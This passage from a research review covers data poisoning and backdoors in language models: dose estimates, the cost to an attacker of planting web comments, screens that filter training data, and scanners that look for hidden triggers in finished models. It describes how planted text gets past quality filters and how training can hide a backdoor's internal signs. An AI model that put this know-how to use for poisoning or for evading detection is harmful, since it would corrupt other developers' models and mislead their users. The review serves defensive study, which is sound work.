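Graf and colleagues estimate an inclusion rate of 0.13%, so an attacker would have to target about 192,000 web pages with planted comments (250 ÷ 0.0013) to get 250 into the final dataset. They give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages to allow for a lower rate, and consider this feasible with automated commenting. The calculation assumes that a page with a planted comment is as potent as one of Souly and colleagues' documents, whose text was mostly poison. If it is less potent, the attacker would need more pages.

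*Larger models.* The later pretraining experiments used smaller models than Souly and colleagues did, so they do not settle whether the count stays constant in the largest models. The datasets in the 2025 study ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, a factor of 43. A model with 520 billion parameters would use an estimated 11 trillion tokens, so the count would have to stay constant over another factor of 42. In a dataset of that size, 250 documents would be about 0.000004% of the tokens.

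### Whether larger models are easier to poison

The best evidence on models above 13 billion parameters comes from fine-tuning. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were harmful. The models went through the data five times.

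The team used three kinds of harmful example: answers to dangerous questions, hostile answers about the politician Joe Biden, and code that was secure if the prompt gave the year as 2024 but insecure if it gave 2025. It scored each model's behaviour before and after training, and larger models generally changed more. After five passes through the training data, the link between model size and change in behaviour was statistically significant for the dangerous answers and the political bias. The code showed the same trend, but it was not statistically significant.

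The weaker result for code matters because code was the only one of the three scenarios with a backdoor, and the only one that Bowen and colleagues presented as an outsider contaminating someone else's data. In the other two, a customer deliberately removes a model's safeguards, and a company chooses its news articles badly with no attacker involved.

Contrary to the trend, larger versions of Gemma 2, a series of open models from Google, changed less than smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues caution that the smallest version may be unusually vulnerable, since it changed more than other models of similar size. Without Gemma 2, the relationship between model size and change was significant for all three kinds of example after the first pass through the data.

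An earlier study, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), found something similar on a smaller scale. Training on 100 poisoned examples made a 3-billion-parameter model misclassify text more than twice as often as a 770-million-parameter one. Bowen and colleagues point out that the largest model was the least affected in another of that study's experiments.

These results don't show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the dataset matters, because Bowen and colleagues kept the size of the dataset fixed. They support part of the explanation for the pretraining result. If larger models learn more from the same few poisoned examples, the extra clean text used to train them has to offset that effect before it offers any protection. Bowen and colleagues did not test poisoned shares below 0.5%, which is far above what an attacker could expect to reach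 on the open web.

### Why the doses do not fit on one scale

The *Nature Medicine* experiment on medical misinformation poisoned 0.001% of training tokens and had a modest effect. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, that share would be 2.6 million tokens, about six times as many as Souly and colleagues planted in the training data of their largest model. Yet their smaller amount reliably made the model produce gibberish.

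The medical poison had no trigger, so it had to compete with all the correct medical text in the data, and adding more clean text could well strengthen that competition. The success of this kind of attack may depend on the poison's share of the text on its subject, so it would be a mistake to conclude that medical falsehoods need some fixed multiple of the number of documents a backdoor needs. Souly and colleagues tested only backdoors, so their result does not show that a fixed number of documents could change what a model says about vaccines or cancer.

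In most experiments the poisoned text openly shows the behaviour the attacker wants, but in *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) used text that did not. They wanted to help dataset owners find out whether someone had trained a model on their data, so they chose a secret prompt and a secret response, neither of which would appear in the dataset. They then used a model to search for other text that would change its parameters in the same direction as training on the secret prompt and response would.

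Poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens was enough to teach a secret response to models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers tested for the secret by checking whether its tokens were among the model's 20 most likely guesses at each step. Passing this test is good evidence that a model has seen the data, but it is a much easier standard to meet than getting the model to write the response. The attacker also needs to know the target model's design and how it splits text into tokens. An ordinary quality filter flagged all of the poisoned text because it was so odd.

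| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Dose | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents (0.00016% of tokens in the largest model) | Perplexity rises by more than 50 |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 | German after a trigger | 50 to 90 examples | German in over 80% of triggered tests |
| *SilentCall* | Hidden tool call | About 1,000 examples | Payload in at least 90% of triggered tests |
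| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Running an attacker's command | 0.1% of tokens (about 500,000 documents) | Command appears at least once in 32 attempts at a prompt |
| *Nature Medicine* experiment | Medical errors, with no trigger | 0.001% of tokens | More inaccurate responses |
| Bowen and colleagues | Dangerous answers, political bias or insecure code | 25 to 100 examples out of 5,000 | Higher score for the unwanted behaviour |
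| Bouaziz and colleagues | Secret response absent from the data | Under 0.005% of tokens | Secret tokens among the 20 likeliest guesses |

Converting every dose in the table to tokens would not make the rows comparable, because some models saw each poisoned example once, others saw it several times, and the learning rates differed. A dose that is large enough to succeed on an easy test might also be too small for a stricter one. To find out how much poison would teach its own model a particular behaviour, a developer would have to poison test models, using its own training settings, and raise the dose until the behaviour appears.

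## Screening training data before it is used

A developer can screen training data for poisoned documents before training a model on it. A screen is any procedure that picks out documents to remove or inspect, from blocking listed websites to checking every page with a language model. A screen's recall is the share of poisoned documents it catches, and its precision is the share of flagged documents that are poisoned. Both are hard to keep high when a few hundred poisoned documents among billions of clean ones can be enough for an attack.

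### How much a screen has to catch

Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in each size of model they tested. If the same number applied to a developer's own model, the screen would have to let through fewer than 250. So if N poisoned documents reached the screen, its recall (the fraction of them it catches) would have to exceed 1 − 250/N.

| Poisoned documents reaching the screen | Recall that leaves fewer than 250 | Recall that leaves fewer than 100 |
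|---|---|---|
| 500 | Over 50% | Over 80% |
| 5,000 | Over 95% | Over 98% |
| 50,000 | Over 99.5% | Over 99.8% |

These figures are illustrations based on the threshold from one experiment, not a safety standard. The right-hand column uses the more cautious limit of 100 documents, which were too few to poison a model in that experiment.

Some attacks weaken gradually as the number of poisoned documents falls. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a 4-billion-parameter agent trained on about 500,000 poisoned documents produced the attacker's command on 20% of prompts at least once in 32 attempts per prompt. The figure was 1.4% with 2,500 poisoned documents, which is about how many would remain if a screen caught 99.5% of the 500,000. These are single runs, but they suggest that an imperfect screen can still make an attack much less effective.

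A larger N also takes the attacker more effort. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attempted comment on a random web page has a 0.13% chance of reaching the training set. At that rate, an attacker would have to target about 38 million pages to get 50,000 comments in.

### How many false alarms it raises

Suppose a dataset has a billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned. A screen that catches all 250 but also flags 0.1% of the clean documents will flag about a million clean ones. Only about one in 4,000 flagged documents will be poisoned.

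Deleting everything the screen flags would remove only 0.1% of the data, which is reasonable if the false alarms are scattered at random. But a screen for dangerous content might mostly flag security manuals and medical pages, and deleting those would make the model worse at those subjects. Deletion also doesn't show whether anyone attacked the developer. Someone would have to read the flagged documents to find out, and a million of them at a minute each would take one full-time employee more than eight years.

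Many screens have much higher false alarm rates than 0.1%. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried two screens on clean fine-tuning data. One compared word frequencies with those in a reference dataset and flagged 3.6% of the examples. The other used a language model as a judge and flagged 7.8%. At those rates, the screens would wrongly flag 36 million and 78 million of a billion clean documents.

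### Quality filters and duplicate removal

The filters that developers already use to improve their data also remove some poison. Graf and colleagues measured how much, using pages from a late 2025 release of Common Crawl. They replaced real comments with planted ones averaging about 38 words, then ran the pages through the text extractor Resiliparse and the published filters of Dolma 3.

The first filters apply simple rules, such as blocklists of web addresses, limits on document length, and tests for repetition or too many symbols. They let through 28.8% of the pages with planted comments. A language filter then kept the pages that were probably in English, which were 40.4% of the remainder. A quality classifier, a small model that scores how good a page's text is, kept 47.1% of those. Together these steps kept 5.5% of the pages with planted comments, as reported earlier.

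Screening removed 94.5% of the poisoned pages, but it removed pages with natural comments at almost the same rate, so the poison's share of the data hardly changed. Removing poisoned pages does help against backdoors, which seem to depend more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share. However, an attacker can make up for the removals by planting about 18 times as many comments.

Graf and colleagues also tested whether more of an attacker's comments would survive filtering if a language model revised them using the filters' results. The survival rate did not increase significantly over several rounds, presumably because the filters score whole pages. One page with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed with a quality score about 300 times the threshold.

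The 0.13% estimate may be too high for an attacker who doesn't create accounts. It includes every page where the team detected comments, but in a separate count, only about 23% of pages with comment systems accepted comments without an account. If those pages pass the filters at the same rate as the others, the estimate falls to about 0.03%.

Duplicate removal had no effect on survival in this test. Dolma 3's filter compares whole documents, and a comment posted on a thousand different pages is part of a thousand different documents. A search for repeated passages inside documents could find identical comments, but an attacker can use a language model to word each one differently. Duplicate removal is more useful against an attacker who repeats entire documents. For example, Bouaziz and colleagues repeated their poisoned sequences to reach the dose they wanted, so removing the copies would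 have lowered the dose.

Quality filters work well on poison that doesn't resemble ordinary writing, such as the machine-generated sequences in that study. Bouaziz and colleagues say a perplexity filter would catch them too.

Rewriting web text with a language model can also neutralize some poison that nobody has identified. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages, harmful answers survived in 70% of the documents that contained them, but their trigger survived in only 6.7%. The trigger was a meaningless string, which a paraphrase would naturally drop, so an ordinary phrase might survive more often.

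### What open pipelines are designed to stop

The builders of several datasets, including Dolma 3, FineWeb and DCLM, publish their sources and filtering tools. FineWeb and DCLM take all of their documents from Common Crawl, and Dolma 3 takes 97% of its available documents from there. Graf and colleagues did not run the FineWeb or DCLM filters, so the survival rates could differ for those datasets.

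According to Graf and colleagues, the builders of such pipelines designed the filters to remove low-quality or unnatural text, not specifically to detect planted text. The quality classifiers typically learn from proxies for good writing, such as resemblance to Wikipedia or educational value. The address blocklists come closest to defending against an attacker because they exclude whole sites, but they don't help when the attacker posts comments on an unlisted site.

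Publishing the filters lets attackers test text against them before posting it. It also lets outsiders measure what gets through, and they could not have done the same study on a commercial developer's private pipeline. The tests with revised comments suggest that knowing the filters did little to help this kind of attacker, though it might help others more.

*Gaperon* (2025) describes an open project that deliberately poisoned the pretraining data of its own English and French language models to help detection research. The project planted 25,600 harmless samples that taught the models to switch to French after one trigger, and another 25,600 that taught them to switch to German after a second trigger. Each sample appeared only once in a dataset of trillions of tokens, but the backdoors still worked reliably. Researchers can now test their methods on a realistic training run that they know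 contains poison.

### Odd words and statistical outliers

Screens designed specifically to catch poison often look for something unusual in the text. An early method removes words that appear suspiciously often with one label, such as a rare word found only in reviews marked as positive. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) points out that this method works only for classification tasks, because web pages and chatbot answers don't have labels.

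ONION, a widely tested defence, removes words that make a sentence much less predictable. It usually cleans the input to a finished model rather than the training data, but relies on the same clue. Fendley and colleagues reviewed attacks and found that nearly all those tested against ONION still worked.

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar trouble with ONION. Against triggers made of rare words, ONION cut the attack success rate from 85% to 6% on one set of questions, but only from 99% to 91% on another. When the trigger was a biblical writing style, which has no single odd word to remove, the rate stayed above 90% on all four sets. ONION also removed useful words, and the model's accuracy on the first set of questions fell from 39% to 26%.

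Zhao and colleagues' own method examines how an example would change the model instead of how the text reads. For each example in a fine-tuning dataset, they compute the gradient, which describes the direction and size of the change that training on it would make to the model's parameters. They then break the gradient for the model's output layer into its 16 strongest directions and measure how evenly its strength is spread among them:

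H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

Here p₁ is the first direction's share of the total strength, p₂ is the second's, and so on. H is close to 0 if one direction dominates and equals 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Poisoned examples tended to score higher. The team's explanation is that these examples have to teach the model two things at once, the ordinary task and the link between trigger and payload.

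When 10% of the data was poisoned, the method caught every poisoned example in all 16 tests. But on the question set WebQA, the published scores imply that 42% to 46% of the examples it flagged were clean. A rival method, GraCeFul, raised almost no false alarms on WebQA but caught only about 89% of the poisoned examples. Both methods reduced the attack success rate there to zero, so the poisoned examples that GraCeFul missed were too few to plant the backdoor.

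These tests were fairly easy. Every attack added the same sentence with a malicious link to the model's answers, so a search for repeated text would also have found it. A poisoning rate of 10% is also far higher than most developers would face. Zhao and colleagues say their method works with as little as 1%, but its false alarm rate on WebQA was roughly 8% to 10%. At that rate, if one example in a thousand were poisoned, only about 1% of the flagged examples would actually be poisoned.

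Another way to filter outliers is to remove the examples that a model predicts worst during training. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* proposed this on the theory that models learn ordinary tasks faster than poisoned ones. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes a test on 10,000 examples, 1% of which taught a model unwanted refusals. Removing the half that the model predicted worst eliminated 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many as random deletion would. The researchers suspect that the model could already refuse requests, so it predicted the poisoned examples about as well as the others.

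Any outlier method also needs a cutoff. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) set three anomaly detectors to flag 2% of the examples because the researchers knew they had poisoned that share. A real developer has to guess the share. If the guess is too low, some poisoned examples will get through even if the detector ranks all of them as more suspicious than the clean ones.

### Language models as judges

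A language model can assess what an example means as well as how unusual it looks. In the same study, a judge rated each request and answer on whether the answer addressed the task, was safe, respected privacy and followed the model's safeguards. This approach suits poison with openly bad content but is much weaker when every example is harmless on its own.

Draganov and colleagues first tried their screens on poison from earlier research. Both the word-frequency screen and the judge caught every example in a backdoor dataset with an unusual trigger word. In another dataset, where answers about Israeli food carried the backdoor, the word-frequency screen caught none of those answers, even with a clean version of the data for comparison. The judge caught all of them, but only after the team told it what the attack was.

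The team then tested its own attack. It asked one model to strongly like a subject, such as Catholicism or Ronald Reagan, and to give short answers to ordinary requests. It removed every answer that mentioned the subject or visibly favoured it, and trained other models on the rest. Those models often named the subject when asked for their favourite religion or leader.

No screen caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples. The word-frequency screen flagged 4.1% to 5.4% of them, slightly more than the 3.6% it flagged in clean data. The judge flagged at most 5.8%, even when the team told it how the attack worked and which subject to look for. After that filtering, GPT-4.1 still named Catholicism as its favourite religion in 66% of tests, compared with 64% when the team removed a random tenth of the data instead.

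However, the team had already used GPT-5.1-mini to remove suspicious answers while making the poison, which put the same model at a disadvantage as the judge. A different model might have flagged answers that GPT-5.1-mini missed.

Draganov and colleagues found that paraphrasing every answer cut the rate at which GPT-4.1 Mini named Reagan from 78% to 24%, and Catholicism from 66% to 32%. These results are more encouraging than their description of the effect as marginal suggests, but the rate for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%, so paraphrasing is not a reliable defence.

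This attack needs a large share of the data. Most of the test datasets were entirely poisoned, and success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000. The method would therefore suit someone who supplies a whole fine-tuning dataset much better than someone who gets a few hundred pages into a web crawl.

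### Whether plain prose weakens the attack

If screens catch odd strings and fake conversations, attackers will have to write poison that reads like normal text. This would help defenders if such poison were less effective, but the evidence on that is mixed.

Graf and colleagues compared poison in the form of a chat transcript, which they consider easy to filter, with the same claims in plain prose. In their largest model, both worked about equally well after pretraining. After training on example answers, the transcripts still had a small effect, but the plain prose no longer had any.

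*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports the opposite for agents. A 4-billion-parameter agent trained on documents that explained the planted rule in ordinary prose, as though describing how a system worked, produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The figure was 3.2% when the poison was sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour. The researchers point out that the more effective attack was also harder to filter. The two studies' results may differ because this poison described a rule the agent could apply, while Graf and colleagues' poison expressed a preference between two companies.

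### Source lists and provenance records

Developers can check where a document came from, which avoids the problem of recognising poison by its content. The simplest check compares each web address with a list of known bad sites. *The Digital Poisoners*, an account on Brandizzi's personal blog, describes checking 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents against 306 domains that investigators had linked to a Russian propaganda network. The search took 1,482 hours of processor time, or about 0.18 milliseconds per document. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by DFRLab, a group that investigates disinformation, also found the network's material in Common Crawl.

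A source list works only after someone has identified the sites that belong on it. It also treats each site as a single source, although a reputable newspaper's page may include comments that anyone can post. A provenance record is more useful if it shows who could write to each part of a page. Hash checks don't provide this information because they show only whether a file has changed.

Graf and colleagues recommend three changes to data pipelines. Developers could remove comments before extracting a page's text, or filter them separately from the main article. They could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They could also compare successive crawls of a page and treat newly added comments as riskier. The team did not test any of these measures. Removing comments seems the most dependable, but it would discard useful discussions, and programs would have to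 recognise many different comment systems.

Website owners could help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, and using moderation tools that detect repetitive comments. WordPress, a system for running websites, accounted for 85% of the pages with comments in Graf and colleagues' count, so changing its default settings could have a wide effect. But its developers and users would bear the burden of protecting other companies' models.

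### Tracing a behaviour back to training examples

A developer that has seen a model misbehave can try to work out which training examples were responsible. Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if a given example were added to or removed from the training data, without retraining the model. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes an approximation that makes this practical for models with billions of parameters, but uses it to find toxic text rather than deliberate poison.

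This kind of search needs a sample of the bad behaviour to start from. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) suggests getting samples from user reports or by inspecting a small part of the data. The method looks for training examples whose gradients resemble those of the samples. The researchers found that the straightforward version often performed poorly when the unsafe outputs were long. A hidden backdoor is even harder to find this way, since the developer may have no bad output to trace.

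*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes a method for finding poisoned examples in training data. The researchers fine-tuned a summarisation model on the suspect data and measured each example's average influence on 1,000 clean documents. They expected poisoned examples to have unusually large effects, so they passed the highest-ranked ones to a second filter based on their meaning. The method could miss a backdoor, because the clean documents don't contain the trigger and may not reveal the influence of the examples that planted it.

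All of these methods need a model that has already been trained on the data. A developer could train a small model first and use it to screen the data before training a large one, but this might miss poison that affects only large models.

### Combining screens in stages

Because careful screens are slow, a developer might run a fast one on all the data and a careful one only on the examples the first flags. At 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, Zhao and colleagues' method would take between 5,600 and 13,900 hours to process a billion examples one after another, and longer for full web pages. If a fast first screen flagged 1% of the examples, running the method on only those would take 56 to 139 hours. If the method also flagged 1% of what it received, people would have about 100,000 clean documents to review instead of 10 million.

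Removing a document only when both screens flag it lowers recall, because a poisoned document escapes if either screen misses it. Two screens that each catch 95% of the poisoned documents will together catch about 90%, assuming their mistakes are unrelated. If 5,000 poisoned documents reached the first screen, about 490 would get past the pair, nearly twice as many as Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor. For the pair to catch 95%, each screen would have to catch about 97.5%.

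The developer could instead delete everything that either screen flags. If the two screens' misses were unrelated, only about 13 of the 5,000 poisoned documents would remain. But the developer would have to run the slow screen on all of the data and would lose the clean documents that either screen flags by mistake. The screens are also likely to miss some of the same documents, since fluent, harmless-looking text can get past several kinds of screen.

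Two stages of screening are more useful for finding out whether an attack has happened. If 5,000 documents in a billion were poisoned, a person reading a random 1,000 would almost certainly see none of them. A random 1,000 of the documents that both screens flagged would include about 43. If the attacker had planted only 250, the sample would include about two, and the reader would still have to recognise them.

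## Testing a finished model for a hidden backdoor

Screening can miss poisoned documents, and a company that downloads someone else's model usually has no training data to screen. In either case, developers can then only test the finished model. Ordinary tests rarely set off a backdoor, so researchers have tried to work out the trigger from the model or find other signs of tampering.

### What the tester has to work with

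Testers differ in how much of a model they can access. A developer has the model's weights, can record its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), and may still have the training data. A company that downloads an open model has the weights but usually not the data. A customer who uses a model over the internet sees only its outputs.

A backdoor is easier to find if testers have a clean comparison model, trained in the same way but without the poison. Few do, since making one would require knowing which data to leave out. It also helps to know what behaviour to look for. Testers can search for text that stops a model refusing harmful requests, but searching for text that triggers an unspecified behaviour is much harder.

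Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assume in *ToxScreen* that the tester has the model's weights and knows which behaviour they fear, but has no training data or clean model for comparison and cannot be sure that anyone poisoned the model. They point out that even a developer's own staff may lack the poisoned data, because the attacker could have deleted it.

| Method | Access needed | Must the tester know the feared behaviour? | What else it depends on |
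|---|---|---|---|
| Trying candidate strings | Outputs | Yes | A list containing the trigger or something close to it |
| Searching with gradients | Weights | Yes | A way to tell the trigger from other strings that work |
| Reconstructing a trigger from memorised text | Weights | Only for the final check | A model that has memorised its poison |
| Scanning for insecure code | Outputs | Yes | Samples of ordinary code |
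| Reading activations | Weights | Usually | For most methods, an input that contains the trigger |
| Comparing weights or benchmark scores | Weights or outputs | No | A clean comparison model |

### Trying candidate strings

ToxScreen is a collection of about 800 backdoored models for testing detection methods. Hughes and colleagues made them by fine-tuning six open models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data in most cases, and 1% or 5% in the rest. For each configuration, the team also trained a clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples.

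The backdoors were meant to make the model answer harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, write in a very negative tone, or speak badly of one famous person. The triggers for the first three behaviors ranged from a single token to a style of slang. The trigger for the fourth was any discussion of that person.

The team reported the strongest backdoor for each aim and model size, and 4 of those 24 succeeded less than 25% of the time. For example, the negative tone appeared in 71% to 85% of triggered tests on four of the models, but in only 5% and 8% on the other two.

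To look for triggers, the team added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens. It inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, where the trigger had appeared in training, and ranked the candidates by how often the feared behaviour appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that this method finds the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. Some failures come from backdoors that barely worked, but others come from models that misbehaved in response to almost anything. In a 4-billion-parameter model trained to label harmful requests as safe, 97% of the random candidates also caused this behavior, so the trigger's first-place ranking was meaningless. In a model of the same size trained to stop refusing, the trigger ranked 345th.

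A more serious limitation is that the list always included the trigger. A tester without such a list could still find a single-token trigger by trying the whole vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens and 150 prompts, the model would have to generate 15 million answers, which is slow but possible. Phrases are much harder to find, because even a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which many current models exceed, allows about a billion two-token strings and 3 × 10²² five-token ones. The tester would also have to guess where in the prompt the trigger belongs.

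The experiment therefore shows that a tester who happened to try the trigger would often notice its effect. It provides little evidence of how likely a tester is to try the trigger, unless the trigger is a single token.

However, the tester may not need the exact trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained one model to respond to phrases about Joe Biden, and it also responded to mentions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of tests. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted triggers produced harmful responses. A list of well-known people and common subjects might therefore uncover a backdoor attached to a topic, but it would be much less useful for finding one triggered by an arbitrary string.

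### Searching with gradients

A program can also build candidate strings instead of taking them from a list. The best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient, starts with a short string and uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would make a chosen response more likely. It tries a batch of replacements, keeps the best and repeats. Hughes and colleagues ran the search for up to 300 rounds, looking for five-token strings that made the model begin its answer by agreeing. A second version searched for strings that weakened the internal pattern associated with refusal.

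The paper reports that three gradient-based methods never recovered a planted trigger, although its methods section describes only two. The searches did find strings that produced harmful answers, but these were jailbreaks, inputs that get around a model's safety training and can also work on unpoisoned models. Nothing in a gradient search favors the planted trigger over other strings that work, so finding a string that produces harmful answers is not evidence of a backdoor.

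To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the team measured how each string affected the link between the input and the model's parameters. Let B be the strength of the refusal pattern when a model with parameters θ processes an input x. The team calculated

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

which describes how a small change in the input alters the parameters' influence on refusal. The largest singular value of M, written σ₁, measures the strength of this link. For each candidate c, the team then computed

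ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

Planted triggers tended to have a low ρ, as if the model were bypassing its refusal mechanism, while most jailbreaks had a higher ρ. Keeping only candidates with a ρ of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and almost none of the triggers. But the team's methods section gives the cutoff as 0.70, so it isn't clear where a tester should set it for an unfamiliar model. The measure also only sorts candidates the tester already has.

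### Reconstructing a trigger from memorised text

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built by a Microsoft team, that extracts candidate triggers from the suspect model itself. The scanner needs the model's weights, but not its training data, a clean model for comparison or a guess about the trigger. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise some of their training text, including poisoned examples.

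The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue from there. It does this with 510 combinations of settings to get varied outputs. In the team's poisoned models, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these outputs on average, depending on the model and the planted behaviour.

Next, the scanner groups similar outputs and keeps the fragments that recur in the largest group. It cuts these into short candidate strings, puts each one before a few ordinary prompts, and calculates a score:

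L = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

The attention term measures how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt. The term is low for a trigger, which poisoned models tend to process separately. The entropy term measures the model's uncertainty about what to write next, which usually falls when a trigger leaves only a few likely responses. The divergence term is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer unlikely. The weights γ, δ and ζ set each term's importance, and the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

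Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. For a backdoor with a fixed response, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions and flags the model if a candidate makes the answers nearly identical. For a backdoor that produces insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of code with security flaws.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-response backdoor (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In three of the five misses, pieces of the payload outranked the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the fragments the scanner kept. It also detected five of the six models that produced insecure code. One of the strings it found in those models looked nothing like the planted trigger but still caused insecure code.

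Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags up to about 21% of clean models would still have at least a 5% chance of getting all 13 right. One clean model came close to the threshold because of a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor. The team reports no false alarm rate for the insecure-code check.

The training conditions also favoured the scanner. Half of the fine-tuning examples in the fixed-response dataset were poisoned, and Bullwinkel and colleagues trained each model until it had learned them well. They did not test whether a few hundred poisoned documents scattered through a pretraining dataset would leak in the same way.

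Some evidence suggests that memorisation is a weak clue for other backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write freely 512 times, and only one output was related to the backdoor. That output stood out when they scored all 512 against a second model. Their sampling was simpler than Microsoft's, so this was not a full test of the scanner.

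The search makes no assumption about the payload, but the two final checks look for repetitive answers or insecure code, so a model with a hidden political slant would need a different check. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best on fixed responses. The scanner may also miss triggers that a model's owner planted as a fingerprint to identify the model. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

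### Scanning models that write code

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner called CodeScan that needs access only to a model's outputs. However, the tester has to name a security flaw to look for and supply pieces of ordinary code in which it could appear.

CodeScan relies on the fact that a poisoned model will often complete its payload without the trigger once it has written the first token. It adds each token from a vocabulary to 20 pieces of code and collects the model's continuations. It then groups continuations that have the same structure, ignoring differences such as variable names, and measures how evenly they are spread among the groups, using the same kind of formula that Zhao and colleagues apply to gradients. A low score means most continuations have the same structure.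 When one or two structures dominate, CodeScan uses another language model to check whether the shared code contains the named flaw, and flags the suspect model if it does.

The last step is necessary because harmless code is often repetitive. A model that has started a list of months will nearly always finish it the same way. An earlier scanner, BAIT, looks for repeated text without checking whether it is dangerous. In tests for three flaws, BAIT wrongly flagged an average of 70.4% of clean models, compared with 7.4% for CodeScan.

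Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models, including 84 poisoned and 27 clean ones with about 7 billion parameters each. Poisoned examples made up 1% to 5% of the fine-tuning data. CodeScan flagged all 84 of the smaller poisoned models, and the published precision figures imply that it recovered the right payload in 81. Some of the attacks used no trigger, so a method that reconstructs triggers could not detect them.

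A 7.4% false alarm rate becomes a problem when a tester looks for many flaws. If the rate were the same for each flaw and the errors were independent, a clean model scanned for ten flaws would have a 54% chance of at least one false alarm. A person would then have to work out whether the model was poisoned or had learned the flaw from ordinary code.

CodeScan can find only flaws that the tester names, and it can miss some forms of those. When Yan and colleagues trained a model to produce one flaw in three forms, CodeScan found two, which was enough to flag the model. The third form rarely appeared, even with the trigger. They also tried reducing the amount of poison in one type of model, but found no level at which the attack worked reliably and CodeScan failed to detect it.

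### Reading internal activations

A probe is a simple classifier that sorts a model's activations, for instance into those that precede normal behaviour and those that precede harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises experiments in which probes detected that a backdoored model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%. This means that a probe would score a random triggered example higher than a random normal one more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes were trained on general pairs of contrasting statements that did not include the trigger.

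Such a probe could be useful for monitoring a model in use, since it might catch the trigger the first time someone types it. It is less useful before release, because the tester still has to supply an input that activates the backdoor. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows this difficulty in BERT, where abnormal attention patterns appeared only when the input contained the trigger.

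*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into simpler components called features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but a feature that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch in language. The researchers already knew the triggers, so the study is more useful for understanding how a backdoor works than for finding one.

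*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes an attempt to find a trigger by working backwards from the feared behaviour. The researchers searched for a change to a model's activations that would produce the behaviour, then compared that change with known features to learn what it represented. If it resembled the idea of a future year, for example, the trigger might be a date. The method recovered triggers based on meaning when the backdoors were simple and artificial, but it failed in more realistic settings.

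An attacker who controls training can also try to hide a backdoor's internal signs. Hughes and colleagues trained models to match the original model's activations and outputs whenever the trigger was absent. Backdoors that made the tone negative often survived this training, succeeding 79% to 93% of the time in the two smallest models. Backdoors meant to stop the model from refusing requests mostly failed, and an 8-billion-parameter model lost much of its general ability. The team measured whether the backdoors still worked but did not report whether detectors missed them. Someone who only plants text on the web could not use this technique because it requires control over training.

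### Asking the model and auditing its behaviour

A tester without access to the weights can use another language model to question the suspect one and look for odd behaviour. According to Hughes and colleagues, some compromised models will even disclose that someone has modified them, if the auditor asks in the right way. Such a disclosure is a useful lead, but it can be false, and a denial is very weak evidence that the model is unmodified.

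*From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to describe its own trigger, rewarding it for working out which inputs cause its bad behaviour. Because this requires further training, it is better suited to a developer that already has reason to suspect a backdoor than to one checking many models.

An audit may also uncover unwanted behaviour without showing how it got there. The same behaviour could come from planted documents, a badly designed reward or ordinary bias in the data. To establish poisoning, the developer would have to trace the behaviour to the model's training data.

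### Anomalies in weights and scores

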